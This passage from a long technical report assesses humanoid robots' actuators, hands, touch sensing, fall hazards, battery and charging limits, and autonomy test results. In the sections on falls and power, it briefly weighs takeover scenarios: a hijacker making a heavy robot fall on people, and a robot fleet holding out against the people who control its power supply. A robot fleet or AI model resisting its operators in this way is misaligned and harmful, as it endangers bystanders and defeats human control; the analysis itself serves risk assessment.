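| Human-equivalence envelope | Share of the operating range in which the joint matches human torque and power | 0.50 |
| Bandwidth | How quickly the joint follows changes in commanded torque | 0.10 |
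| Efficiency | Mechanical power out divided by electrical power in, against a target | 0.10 |
| Heat | Torque that the joint sustains in the task's own rhythm, against what a person needs | 0.10 |

The total, which Sunbeam calls the Human-Level Actuation Score, is a weighted average over joints and tasks:

Score = Σₜ *w*ₜ Σⱼ *u*ⱼₜ · *s*ⱼₜ

where *s*ⱼₜ is the score of joint *j* in task *t*, *u*ⱼₜ is the joint's share of the mechanical work in that task, and *w*ₜ is the importance of the task. A person scores 1 by definition. Testers have to fix all the weights in advance, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to flatter a product.

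Sunbeam demonstrates the method on an invented robot with 12 joints. The ankle in walking shows how the most important factor works:

| Speed (rad/s) | Human torque (Nm) | Robot torque (Nm) | Share of human power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 36 | 0.151 | Pass |
| 9 | 32 | 35 | 0.181 | Pass |
| 10 | 34 | 34 | 0.214 | Pass |
| 11 | 33 | 30 | 0.228 | Fail |
| 12 | 30 | 27 | 0.226 | Fail |

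The shares of the three passes add up to 0.546. This ankle is good enough for a moderate walk but too weak for a brisk one, and a single peak-torque figure would not show that difference. Over three tasks (walking, stairs and reaching with a 5 kg load), the invented robot scores 0.636. If every joint must beat the human figure by 10 per cent, the score drops to 0.515, because several joints only just passed.

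Sunbeam describes the robot's total score of 0.636 as roughly 64 per cent of human capability, with most of the score coming from near-perfect marks on five of the six factors. The remaining factor, the envelope, averages about 0.30 with the same joint and task weights, so the robot matches human torque over less than a third of the range that counts. On stairs, its knee and hip match a person over less than 9 per cent of the range, yet each joint still scores about 0.53. A buyer should look at the envelope figures first, because the total is easy to misread. Sunbeam also suggests minimum marks for critical joints, so that strong arms could not compensate for weak knees.

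Another flaw in the example is that its table uses an ankle torque of 30 to 34 Nm, while Sunbeam's survey of human data gives 90 to 143 Nm at push-off. The larger torque cannot apply across the example's range of speeds, because 90 Nm at 8 radians per second would be 720 watts, far above the survey's upper figure of 260 watts. The ankle probably reaches its greatest torque slightly before its greatest speed. Anyone applying the method to a real robot would first have to choose which human curve to use.

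The temperature limit is also rather lenient. A joint that warms at just under 0.5 °C per second gains almost 30 °C in a minute, so ten seconds at that rate is little guide to how the joint would cope with a working shift. The separate heat factor is more informative for a fleet because it is measured by repeating the task's pattern of load and rest until the temperature settles or a set warming period has passed.

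Sunbeam's standard deals with each joint separately. It doesn't cover whether the robot can coordinate its joints or recover from a push, and its worked example leaves out the fingers.

### Hands: joints, force and wear

Sunbeam counts 20 degrees of freedom in the fingers and thumb of each human hand. Together, the two hands have 40 of the body's 110 degrees of freedom, or more than a third.

Some robot hands now have nearly as many degrees of freedom as human hands. By their makers' figures, Unitree's three-fingered hand for the G1 has 7, Figure's 2024 humanoid had 16 per hand, and Tesla and 1X have advertised hands with 22. Counting methods differ, and the joints may still be weak, slow or imprecise.

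Force is harder to provide because a finger has little room for a motor. For a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle to press with 20 N, the knuckle needs 1.6 Nm of torque. A motor thin enough to fit inside a finger can sustain perhaps 0.005 Nm, so it would need a gear ratio of at least 320, which multiplies the rotor's effective inertia at the knuckle by about 100,000. The finger would be strong, but too stiff to yield when it touched something. Many designers instead put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables that work like human tendons, but the cables stretch, rub and eventually fray.

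Robot makers publish how much a robot can carry more often than how hard its fingers can press. An exception is the Chinese company Inspire Robots, which sells its RH56 hand to other robot makers and lists about 10 N per finger and 15 N for the thumb for a common version. A healthy man can squeeze a grip gauge with 400 N or more. Ten newtons per finger is enough for a cup or a shirt, but not for a tight jar lid or many hand tools.

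Sunbeam's proposed hand test would make such comparisons fairer. The robot grips objects with built-in sensors in three different ways, raises its force from 0 to 20 N over two seconds, holds that force and then lets go. The tester also measures the smallest force the hand can control, ideally below 1 N, because even a strong hand would do badly with eggs, cables or people if it could not press gently. In another part of the test, the hand opens and closes up to six times a second.

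There is little evidence on how robot hands wear, and most of it is discouraging. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks states that nobody has built jointed fingers with enough robustness, force and lifetime for real industrial use. He gives no lifetime figures, but he has visited more than 100 factories and sold thousands of factory robots through his former company, Rethink Robotics. Industry still relies on suction cups and on grippers with two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Schunk, a German supplier, sells over 1,000 kinds of parallel gripper.

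A hand that closes once every five seconds for 20 hours a day closes 14,400 times daily, or about 5.3 million times a year. If its cables lasted a million closings, they would need replacing every ten weeks. People could do that work, but without them the robots would have to replace the cables themselves, using hands that are also wearing out.

Brooks also describes a way around the problem, which is to adapt objects to poor hands. Soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, because suction grabs a soft package faster than any other method. Lee's suggestion of bigger knobs relies on the same idea. Humanoid makers, however, advertise machines that can take over existing jobs without any such changes.

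### Brooks's argument about touch

In an essay dated 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*), Brooks calls the idea that humanoids will do people's manual work just as well and more cheaply within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a stake in the question because his current company, Robust.AI, builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they have no legs. His reasoning is still worth considering because he identifies a specific kind of missing data.

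Brooks argues that engineers carefully prepared the data behind machine learning's great successes in speech, images and language, which enthusiasts attribute to large networks and plenty of raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique inherited from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, imitating the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models use text, which people invented to store and send language.

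Nobody has developed a standard way to record a touch, transmit it and play it back to another person. As a result, nobody knows which parts of the signal a learning system needs, and no large archive of touch recordings exists.

Brooks cites a 1979 study by Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist, which found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of the human hand, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some react to steady pressure and others to its onset or release. Certain nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person tightens their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force.

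Brooks shows how much touch matters with two films from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

Humanoid companies were collecting mostly visual data. According to Brooks, Figure planned to train its robots on first-person video of people at work, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. When companies use teleoperation, the operator gets little or no sense of force. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that such robots are precise to about one to three centimetres. That is precise enough to fold towels, where the robot can see its grip and only has to open and close its hand.

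Brooks adds that companies may be learning the wrong thing. A typical policy maps current sensor readings directly to the next motion, but he suspects that people follow a plan of small steps and use touch to adjust each one. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Some laboratories are trying to collect better data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a robot hand is fixed about 10 cm from a person's gloved hand and copies its movements. Touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact, and the wearer feels the forces at the joints but not at the fingertips, a detail Brooks corrected after asking Agrawal. Robot makers are also adding sensors. Figure said in October 2025 that the fingertips of its third humanoid could detect a force of three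 grams, about 0.03 N. That is impressive, but sensing a small force is much simpler than sensing texture, stretch and the beginning of a slip over a whole hand.

### How far vision can go without touch

The match films support a weaker claim than Brooks needs. They show that a woman who had learned to light a match with touch was slow without it, but still succeeded. A commenter on the essay made a related point, citing Kim Stenger, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a hospital ward requires. He argues that a system without touch cannot reach into a bag, tell several unseen objects apart and pull out the right one, as a person can by feel.

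Another reader recalled that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because they had no experience of the things words refer to. Brooks concedes in the essay that the models' success astonished him and most researchers. Enough video could surprise the sceptics again. The same reader noted that the comparison is weak because the internet had an enormous supply of text but has no similar supply of data on skilled hand movements.

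Later results partly support the optimists. Holson proposed a set of household challenges that he thought would be hard for robots, and Physical Intelligence has since solved several of them using cameras and no force sensing. Brooks told a reader that current approaches would not learn such tasks at any speed, which now looks too strong.

His argument is stronger for contacts that a camera cannot see, such as a plug going into a socket behind a cabinet, a screw starting to cross its thread, or a hand under a patient's back. Even without skin, though, a robot arm with low-ratio drives can estimate force from its motor currents. That would probably be enough to notice that a plug has jammed, but much less useful for noticing that a wet glass is slipping, because the slip begins at the skin and hardly changes the load on the joints. Brooks similarly says that some of the sensing has to be in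 the material that touches the object.

This suggests that robots in a human-maintained fleet could take over work that relies on sight long before they can do repairs, nursing or wiring. How soon they can do those jobs depends on whether someone finds a cheap way to collect touch data, and nobody has yet shown one that works on a large scale.

### The danger of a falling robot

Brooks's second objection to humanoids concerns their legs. People use little energy when they walk because their tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids are stiff, and they recover from a stumble by driving their motors very hard. If the recovery works, the legs push the extra energy back into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs swing freely at high speed and hit whatever is in the way.

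Size makes this much worse. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, so Brooks estimates that it has eight times the energy. For a plain fall, the factor is 16, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high. Real robots differ a little less than this scaling predicts. If the 35 kg G1 carries its centre of mass 0.65 m above the ground and the 90 kg Atlas 0.95 m, the energies are roughly 220 and 840 joules. A 10 kg weight would have to drop 8.6 m to reach the larger figure. The motors add more energy if they are still pushing.

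Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He says he was once far too close to a Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell. He doesn't expect any authority to certify walking robots to share spaces with people until someone builds a much safer kind.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility replied that separating robots from people with a barrier is normal in industry, so humanoids can already work that way. The commenter said older Digits stored energy in fibreglass springs, which newer ones imitate with motors and software. The commenter also called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure "conservative". Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Agility has since presented Digit 5 as its first humanoid designed to work safely close to people, but nobody outside the company has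 yet tested that claim in regular use.

Humanoids can fall dangerously, so they are kept behind barriers, and this limits how many jobs a human-maintained fleet can take over. The same tendency would help a hijacker, who could hurt people simply by making a 90 kg robot fall on them.

### Energy budgets

The running time of a robot is its usable battery capacity divided by its average power:

*t* = *E* / *P*

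A humanoid that used 100 watts for its computer and sensors, 200 watts for walking and balance, and 100 watts for its arms and electrical losses would draw 400 watts in total. A 1.2 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery would run it for 1,200 / 400 = 3 hours.

A humanoid robot can realistically run for three hours on one battery charge. In March 2025 Agility Robotics stated a maximum of four hours for Digit, and the smaller G1 runs for about two.

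Very little of this energy goes into the task. Lifting a 22.7 kg container by one metre takes 223 joules. A robot that did this every ten seconds would use an average of 22 of its 400 watts for lifting. The rest would go into moving its own body, computing and making heat.

Adding another 1.2 kWh of battery capacity would almost double the running time of a 60 kg robot, but it would also heat leg motors that are already hard to keep cool. At about 0.2 kWh per kilogram of pack, the extra capacity adds 6 kg. The leg motors would need around 10 per cent more torque to carry it and, because heat rises with the square of torque, would produce 21 per cent more heat.

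People store far more energy per kilogram than robots do. Fat contains about 10.5 kWh per kilogram, while a good lithium-ion cell contains 0.25 to 0.3. Robots make up part of the difference by using energy more efficiently. Muscles turn about a fifth to a quarter of food energy into motion, whereas Sunbeam sets a target of 80 per cent for an actuator in walking. Even so, a kilogram of fat yields ten to thirteen times as much useful work as a kilogram of battery. A man with 15 kg of body fat carries more than 100 times the energy in a 1.2 kWh battery.

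Power consumption is much less of a problem. According to Sunbeam's survey, walking takes a person an extra 3 to 4 watts per kilogram, or 225 to 300 watts for a 75 kg man. The robot in the example uses 400 watts, which is not much more. A person's daily food, 2,500 kilocalories, is equivalent to 2.9 kWh, enough to run that robot for about seven hours. That much electricity is cheap almost everywhere, but the robot cannot carry a day's supply and has to return to a charger several times a day.

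### Digit 5: ninety minutes of work, nine of charging

Faster charging can make up for a small battery. On 15 October 2026 Agility Robotics announced that Digit 5 would run for 90 minutes and recharge in 9, with batteries from the company Nyobolt. Agility gives this as a ratio of 10:1 between working and charging, against 2:1 for Digit 4, and promises more than 20 hours of work a day. The theoretical maximum is

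24 × 90 / (90 + 9) = 21.8 hours

At the older ratio, the robot could work 16 hours a day (24 × 2/3). The Robot Report writes that Digit 5 will operate for about 22 hours "on a charge". That cannot be right if a charge lasts 90 minutes, because the robot would need 14 or 15 charges to work that long.

Agility's promise of 20 hours of work a day is consistent with its other numbers. It allows 108 minutes for each cycle, which leaves nine minutes for the robot to walk to the charger, dock and walk back. Walking to and from a charger at the far end of a large warehouse might take up much of that time.

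These figures are still plans. In August, Ticong (2026) described the 20-hour day as a target in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, and Agility expects to give customers early access only in the first half of 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* notes that the company has released neither the battery's capacity nor the number of charges it will last. Fourteen and a half charges a day add up to about 5,300 a year, while many ordinary lithium-ion cells lose a good part of their capacity after one or two thousand. If Digit's battery lasted 2,000 full charges, a busy warehouse would have to replace each robot's battery about every four and a half months.

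A charger must also supply ten times the robot's average power to replace 90 minutes' worth of energy in nine minutes, or 4 kilowatts for a robot that uses 400 watts. Each robot is on a charger for one eleventh of the time. If the robots took perfectly even turns, a fleet of 1,000 would need 91 charging stations, compared with 333 at the 2:1 ratio, so fast charging saves floor space as well as time. The number of hours Digit actually works in warehouses depends at least as much on the supply of suitable tasks as on the battery.

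### Swapping batteries and depending on chargers

The alternative is to swap the battery and charge it outside the robot. Crews at the Beijing half-marathon swapped batteries by hand in about ten seconds. iXBT Live's *Agility Robotics оснащает своего робота новыми аккумуляторами* reports that Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, already changes its own battery, and raises the question of why Agility did not do the same. A robot that ran for two hours and took three minutes to change batteries could work 24 × 120/123 = 23.4 hours a day, slightly longer than Digit 5 at its best.

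Swapping also allows slow charging, which is easier on the cells, but it requires more batteries. If a battery runs for two hours and takes two hours to charge, each robot needs two, so a fleet of 1,000 needs 2,000 batteries and the racks to hold them. The exchange mechanism also adds latches and electrical contacts that can wear or jam. Agility's approach has fewer moving parts but depends more heavily on a special battery from a single supplier, a risk that TecnoAndroid says the company acknowledges.

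With either approach, robots still depend on the electricity grid. If the power to a site fails while the charge levels of its Digit 5s are spread evenly between full and empty, half of the robots will stop within 45 minutes and the rest within 90. They could last longer by standing still or sitting down, but they would do no work. Robots that swap batteries could continue until they had used up the charged ones on the racks. For a hijacker, 45 minutes may be enough, but a fleet holding out against the people who run its power supply would need to take over that supply too.

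## Controlled tests: which tasks robots do without help

A robot's motors, hands and batteries limit what it could do. Whether it finishes a job without help also depends on its policy, and the only way to find out is to give it the job many times and count the successes. This is slow because every trial needs a real robot and a person to put everything back afterwards.

### Epoch's grades for 14 tasks

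Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed existing evidence on 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI but ran no trials. For each task, they looked for the best autonomous robot of any shape and considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. They left out scripted and teleoperated machines, which excluded most industrial robots. Their grades describe what robots could do in February 2026.

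| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value, up to the field's safety and quality standards | Picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities shown under controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
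| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The two production grades are based on Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, neither of which is a humanoid. Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows warehouse items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help with items it cannot handle. Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence than a published trial.

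The lower grades depend heavily on how the reviewers defined the task. For cabling, they required a robot to connect at least three types of cable inside a PC case so that the computer starts, and nobody had tried that. One laboratory's robot did insert four kinds of rigid connector with 100 per cent success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99 per cent reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. A factory that needs only that one task done could reasonably grade the technology higher. Robots are much further from assembling furniture. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held identical planks in position while a person drove in all the screws.

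Robots are better at navigating than at handling objects because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room while 10 cm off course, but it will miss a glass if its hand is off by that much. Warehouse picking works because the owner can design the building around the robot.

### Speed and transfer

Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do these tasks. Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as a worker to sort parcels, and Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Folding jeans took at least ten times as long, and folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long.

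Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is two and a half eight-hour shifts, but a robot four times slower than a worker would still do only 5/8 of the worker's daily output. If each robot were ten times slower, it would take four to match one worker. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds laundry.

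The reviewers regard transfer to new tasks and settings as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have fine-tuned on one task in one place, and the reviewers advise readers not to assume that it could do the task elsewhere. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, in earlier benchmarks, control policies were usually more sensitive to the camera's position and to where the robot and objects start than to lighting or background. Moving a camera slightly may therefore reduce performance more than repainting the room.

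The way companies sell robot models also shows that transfer is still limited. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence has also published some of the most detailed tests of whether a robot's skills transfer to new places. In 2025 it tested a model called π0.5 only in places absent from the training data, using mock homes for the measured comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic check (*π0.5*, 2025). The training data came from about 104 homes, according to Rivière and Denain, and the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves. π0.5 made beds and put clothes into laundry baskets, though often not on the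 first attempt.

π0.7 followed in April 2026. The main change was in how the company labelled its training data, as Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain. Each recording carries its length, a quality mark from 1 to 5 and a flag wherever the robot made a mistake. Training on good and bad recordings without such labels would give a policy that averages the two. With the labels, the company can train on failures too, and then instruct the robot to work fast, at the highest quality and without mistakes. When the team left out the labels, the model did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also did worse when the team left out recordings of robots' own attempts.

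The team gave the robot 14 sets of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen before, and it followed most of them. Across all experiments, success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 per cent for tasks outside it.

The model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of these arms folding anything. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate as 80 per cent. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with these arms either, did about equally well by remote control on their first attempts.

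In a test with an air fryer, the robot got a sweet potato into the fryer in 5 per cent of attempts on its own and in 95 per cent when a person talked it through the steps, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The team then trained a second policy on a person's instructions for several new tasks, and it guided the robot almost as well as the person had.

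How new the air fryer was to the robot is disputed. The team found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material from a public dataset. The Decoder found that the public material shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is close to what the robot had to do with the potato. The company concedes that nobody can be certain which tasks are new in a dataset this large. This weakens the claim that the robot invented a solution, but the skill would be useful in a household either way.

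Figure has tested its humanoids in more homes. They completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if they finished the whole task. The company pays people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this over a year, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. Figure chose the tasks and published the results itself, so the 56 per cent success rate needs independent confirmation.

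These results affect Epoch's household grades as follows:

- Laundry and tidying stay at "validated in lab". A success rate of 56 per cent is too low for a product, but the evidence of transfer is much broader than it was in February.
- Taking out the trash has moved up within its grade. Robots running π0.7 can replace the bag in a trash can, and in February no robot had shown that it could take a bag out of an indoor bin. A robot would still have to close the bag and carry it outdoors.
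- Kitchen cleaning has also moved a little, since π0.7 follows instructions in kitchens it has not seen. But three to six instructions are far less than a full clean-up after a meal.
- Cooking probably remains at the lowest grade. Robots can now peel cucumbers and slice a courgette, which people had done for them in earlier cooking demonstrations. Epoch's definition also asks for a pasta dish, a salad, and new recipes learned from fewer than ten examples.

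The grades for furniture, cabling, plant watering, parcel sorting, warehouse picking and navigation date from February, and some may already be too low. For example, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders says its success rate rose with each new version, although a remote team still steps in.

### Holson's household challenge

Companies usually choose the tasks they demonstrate. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, the roboticist Brooks quoted on robots' precision, proposed five events for companies' robots, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and filmed himself doing the tasks. His rules, which IEEE Spectrum published, require a general-purpose robot to complete a task autonomously in a real-time video without cuts, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did.

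Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) announced gold in three events and silver in the other two.

| Event | Best task completed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | The robot must hold the door open while it passes through |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver) | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, which ruled out gold |
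| Tools | Using a key (gold) | The robot must turn the key around without putting it down |
| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag (silver) | The robot must separate the bag's thin edges |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan (gold) | Water, grease and a soft sponge |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports 11 of 15 tasks completed. That total probably includes peeling an orange, which Physical Intelligence does not count because the robot broke the rules by using a metal tool.

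The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and completed 72 per cent of the steps. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. The company also fine-tuned a general vision-language model that had no previous robot training. That model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9 per cent.

A robot can win a gold medal with one good video, even if it fails half the time. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing the average success rate, which the videos don't show. Rivière and Denain also noticed that the robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

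The robot has no force sensors, so the company uses a camera on its wrist instead. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows how far the bread gives way. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still has doubts about reliability and safety, because the same robot might fail with a different table, lamp or sock. Each step toward wider use seems to take about ten times as much data. He has since published a harder set of tasks.

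### Toyota's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies

Physical Intelligence's comparison suggests that broad robot training matters, but the company sells models trained this way. The Toyota Research Institute tested this much more rigorously in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compares two ways of teaching a robot a job. A single-task policy trains only on demonstrations of that job. A pretrained policy first trains on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, and then on the demonstrations of the job.

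The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and, according to Rivière and Denain, 47,000 in simulation. Each policy had 50 real attempts per task and condition. For each attempt, a tester arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the camera image, then ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which, restoring the arrangement after each run. Other staff checked about 27 per cent of the runs and disagreed with the original verdict in 2.3 per cent of those.

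Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the pretraining, the pretrained policy with fine-tuning was clearly better on 3 under familiar conditions and on 10 when the team altered the conditions.

Pretraining also reduced the amount of training data needed. The single-task policy never managed to set a breakfast table, one of the new jobs, but the pretrained policy sometimes did. With 15 per cent of the demonstrations for this job, the pretrained policy got further through the steps than the single-task policy did with all of them. Across five complex simulated tasks, it matched the single-task policy's performance with less than 30 per cent of the data.

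Pretraining was much less useful without fine-tuning. On real robots, a pretrained policy that hadn't been fine-tuned was never clearly better than the single-task policy and was clearly worse in 3 of 8 comparisons, though an error in how the team processed the data may have contributed. Fine-tuning also went wrong occasionally. In a simulated test of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy failed to move the robot in 89 of 200 runs.

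The success rates are a poor measure of how useful these robots are, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for about half the attempts to fail. The comparison between policies is more informative, and it supports the view that a fleet's maker could add new jobs with less data each time, though someone would still have to collect some data for each job.

### RoboColosseum: strangers set the tasks

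*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the year's strongest test from outside the robot companies. Between 17 September and 28 October, it compared robot control policies 5,699 times at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. RoboArena, an earlier project of the same kind, had published 612 comparisons.

In the open part of the test, an evaluator invented a task from whatever was at hand and wrote an instruction for it. Two models then attempted the task one after the other on the same robot, and the evaluator did not know which models they were. Five of the models tested were vision-language-action policies. The other three were general AI models, which did about as well. Engineers had prepared the policies for each type of robot but not for the tasks.

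The team sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and handling soft objects, and no model succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any category. The success rate fell from 30.7 per cent on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4 per cent on tasks rated 9 or 10.

The results were very different when the policies were trained for a task. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, using the same robot and location as the test, and then gave each policy 25 attempts per task.

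| Robot | Examples of tasks | Best policy's average success | Worst policy's average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | Stacking bowls, standing up a bottle | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Franka, a research arm | Closing a laptop, opening a drawer | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | Sweeping with a dustpan, stacking cups | 93.6% | 20.0% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | Carrying a box, folding a towel, hanging up keys | 0% | 0% |

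The G1 attempted tasks 625 times with five policies and never completed one. On average it met between 13 and 23 per cent of the criteria for progress. Nguyen and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but the humanoid had to balance and sometimes walk while it handled objects, and 100 demonstrations may be too few for such a complicated body. Figure's home trials suggest that a humanoid can do better with far more data and support from a company's engineers. Still, the G1 is one of the cheapest humanoids on the market, so its results are a useful guide to what a buyer could do with it using published models.

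A policy's success at one task was a poor predictor of its success at another. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away 22 times. π0.5 at least nearly closed a laptop lid in every attempt, and fully closed it in 17.

RoboColosseum is not entirely independent, because several of its researchers, including the corresponding author, also built MolmoAct2, which did best of the five policies in the open part. For two of the three robots in that part, the policies had also trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. Evaluators could not see which model they were judging, which limits favouritism but would not remove any advantage MolmoAct2 had from the data.

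### Few trials and chosen settings

Small trials cannot distinguish a fairly good robot from a dependable one. A robot that succeeds in all 25 of its attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 89 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that a robot is at least 99 per cent reliable takes about 300 successes in a row. With 50 attempts and a success rate near one half, as in many of Toyota's tests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

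More trials would help, but *X2Real* (2026) points out that the supply of robots and test sites limits their number. Laboratories also use different hardware and rules, so their percentages are hard to compare. *RoboDojo* (2026) presents one remedy, a real-robot test that researchers can use remotely, with standard equipment and a standard way of resetting the scene. Its trials are easier to repeat, but they lack the variety of RoboColosseum's food courts and dormitories.

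Public rankings also have problems. RoboArena relied on volunteers to compare pairs of policies, and some teams did not finish all the evaluations they took on, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* RoboArena's organisers now mark models with few results. No model wins on all three leaderboards that the essay compares. Even within RoboColosseum, π0.5 ranked last of the five policies on the Franka arm before task training and first after it.

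Companies' reports on their own robots add another bias, because the company chooses which tasks to try and when to publish. Staff also reset the scene between attempts and may stop a robot before it breaks something. None of the trials above shows how well a robot would work for a month without anyone resetting the scene.

### Compounding errors and recovery

Long jobs magnify small error rates. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is

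*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps would complete a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

But the formula treats every error as final, and many errors are not. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. Suppose that after a failed attempt the robot detects the problem and is able to try again with probability *r*. The chance *s* that it eventually completes the step is then

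*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · *s*, which gives *s* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) · *r*)

If a robot succeeds on 95 per cent of attempts at a step (*p* = 0.95) and can recover and retry after 90 per cent of its failures (*r* = 0.9), it eventually completes the step about 99.5 per cent of the time (*s*) and a 20-step job 90 per cent of the time. Retries add less than 5 per cent to the number of attempts. Reducing the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent without any recovery would help less, because the robot would complete the job only 82 per cent of the time.

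Errors also do less damage when a job consists of separate items. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human help. After a bad fold, the robot could go on to the next napkin. If one bad fold had ended the run, its chance of folding 850 napkins would have been 0.6 per cent.

Recovery is difficult to learn from demonstrations, because skilled operators make few mistakes. After an error, the robot may face a scene unlike anything in its training data, so it is more likely to fail again. The formula assumes that steps are independent, so the real odds can be worse than it predicts. Training on failed attempts, as π0.7 was trained, may help. Recap, a method also from Physical Intelligence, may also help. In Recap, people correct the robot while it works, and it then practises alone. TecnoAndroid's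 *Robot, la nuova era domestica* reports that performance more than doubled with Recap in Physical Intelligence's internal tests.

*Zetta ζ* (2026) describes a way to help a robot recover from failures without retraining its policy. A separate program checks for known kinds of failure, such as a lost grip, and starts a suitable correction. In tests on LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark where dropped objects never break, corrections developed for one task also worked on others with similar failures.

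In a real kitchen, an object the robot mishandles may break, and the robot cannot undo overcooking. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason cooking is so hard. Companies currently rely on people to handle many of the remaining errors. Vulcan calls for a worker, and Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have needed people to operate them remotely in many unusual cases.

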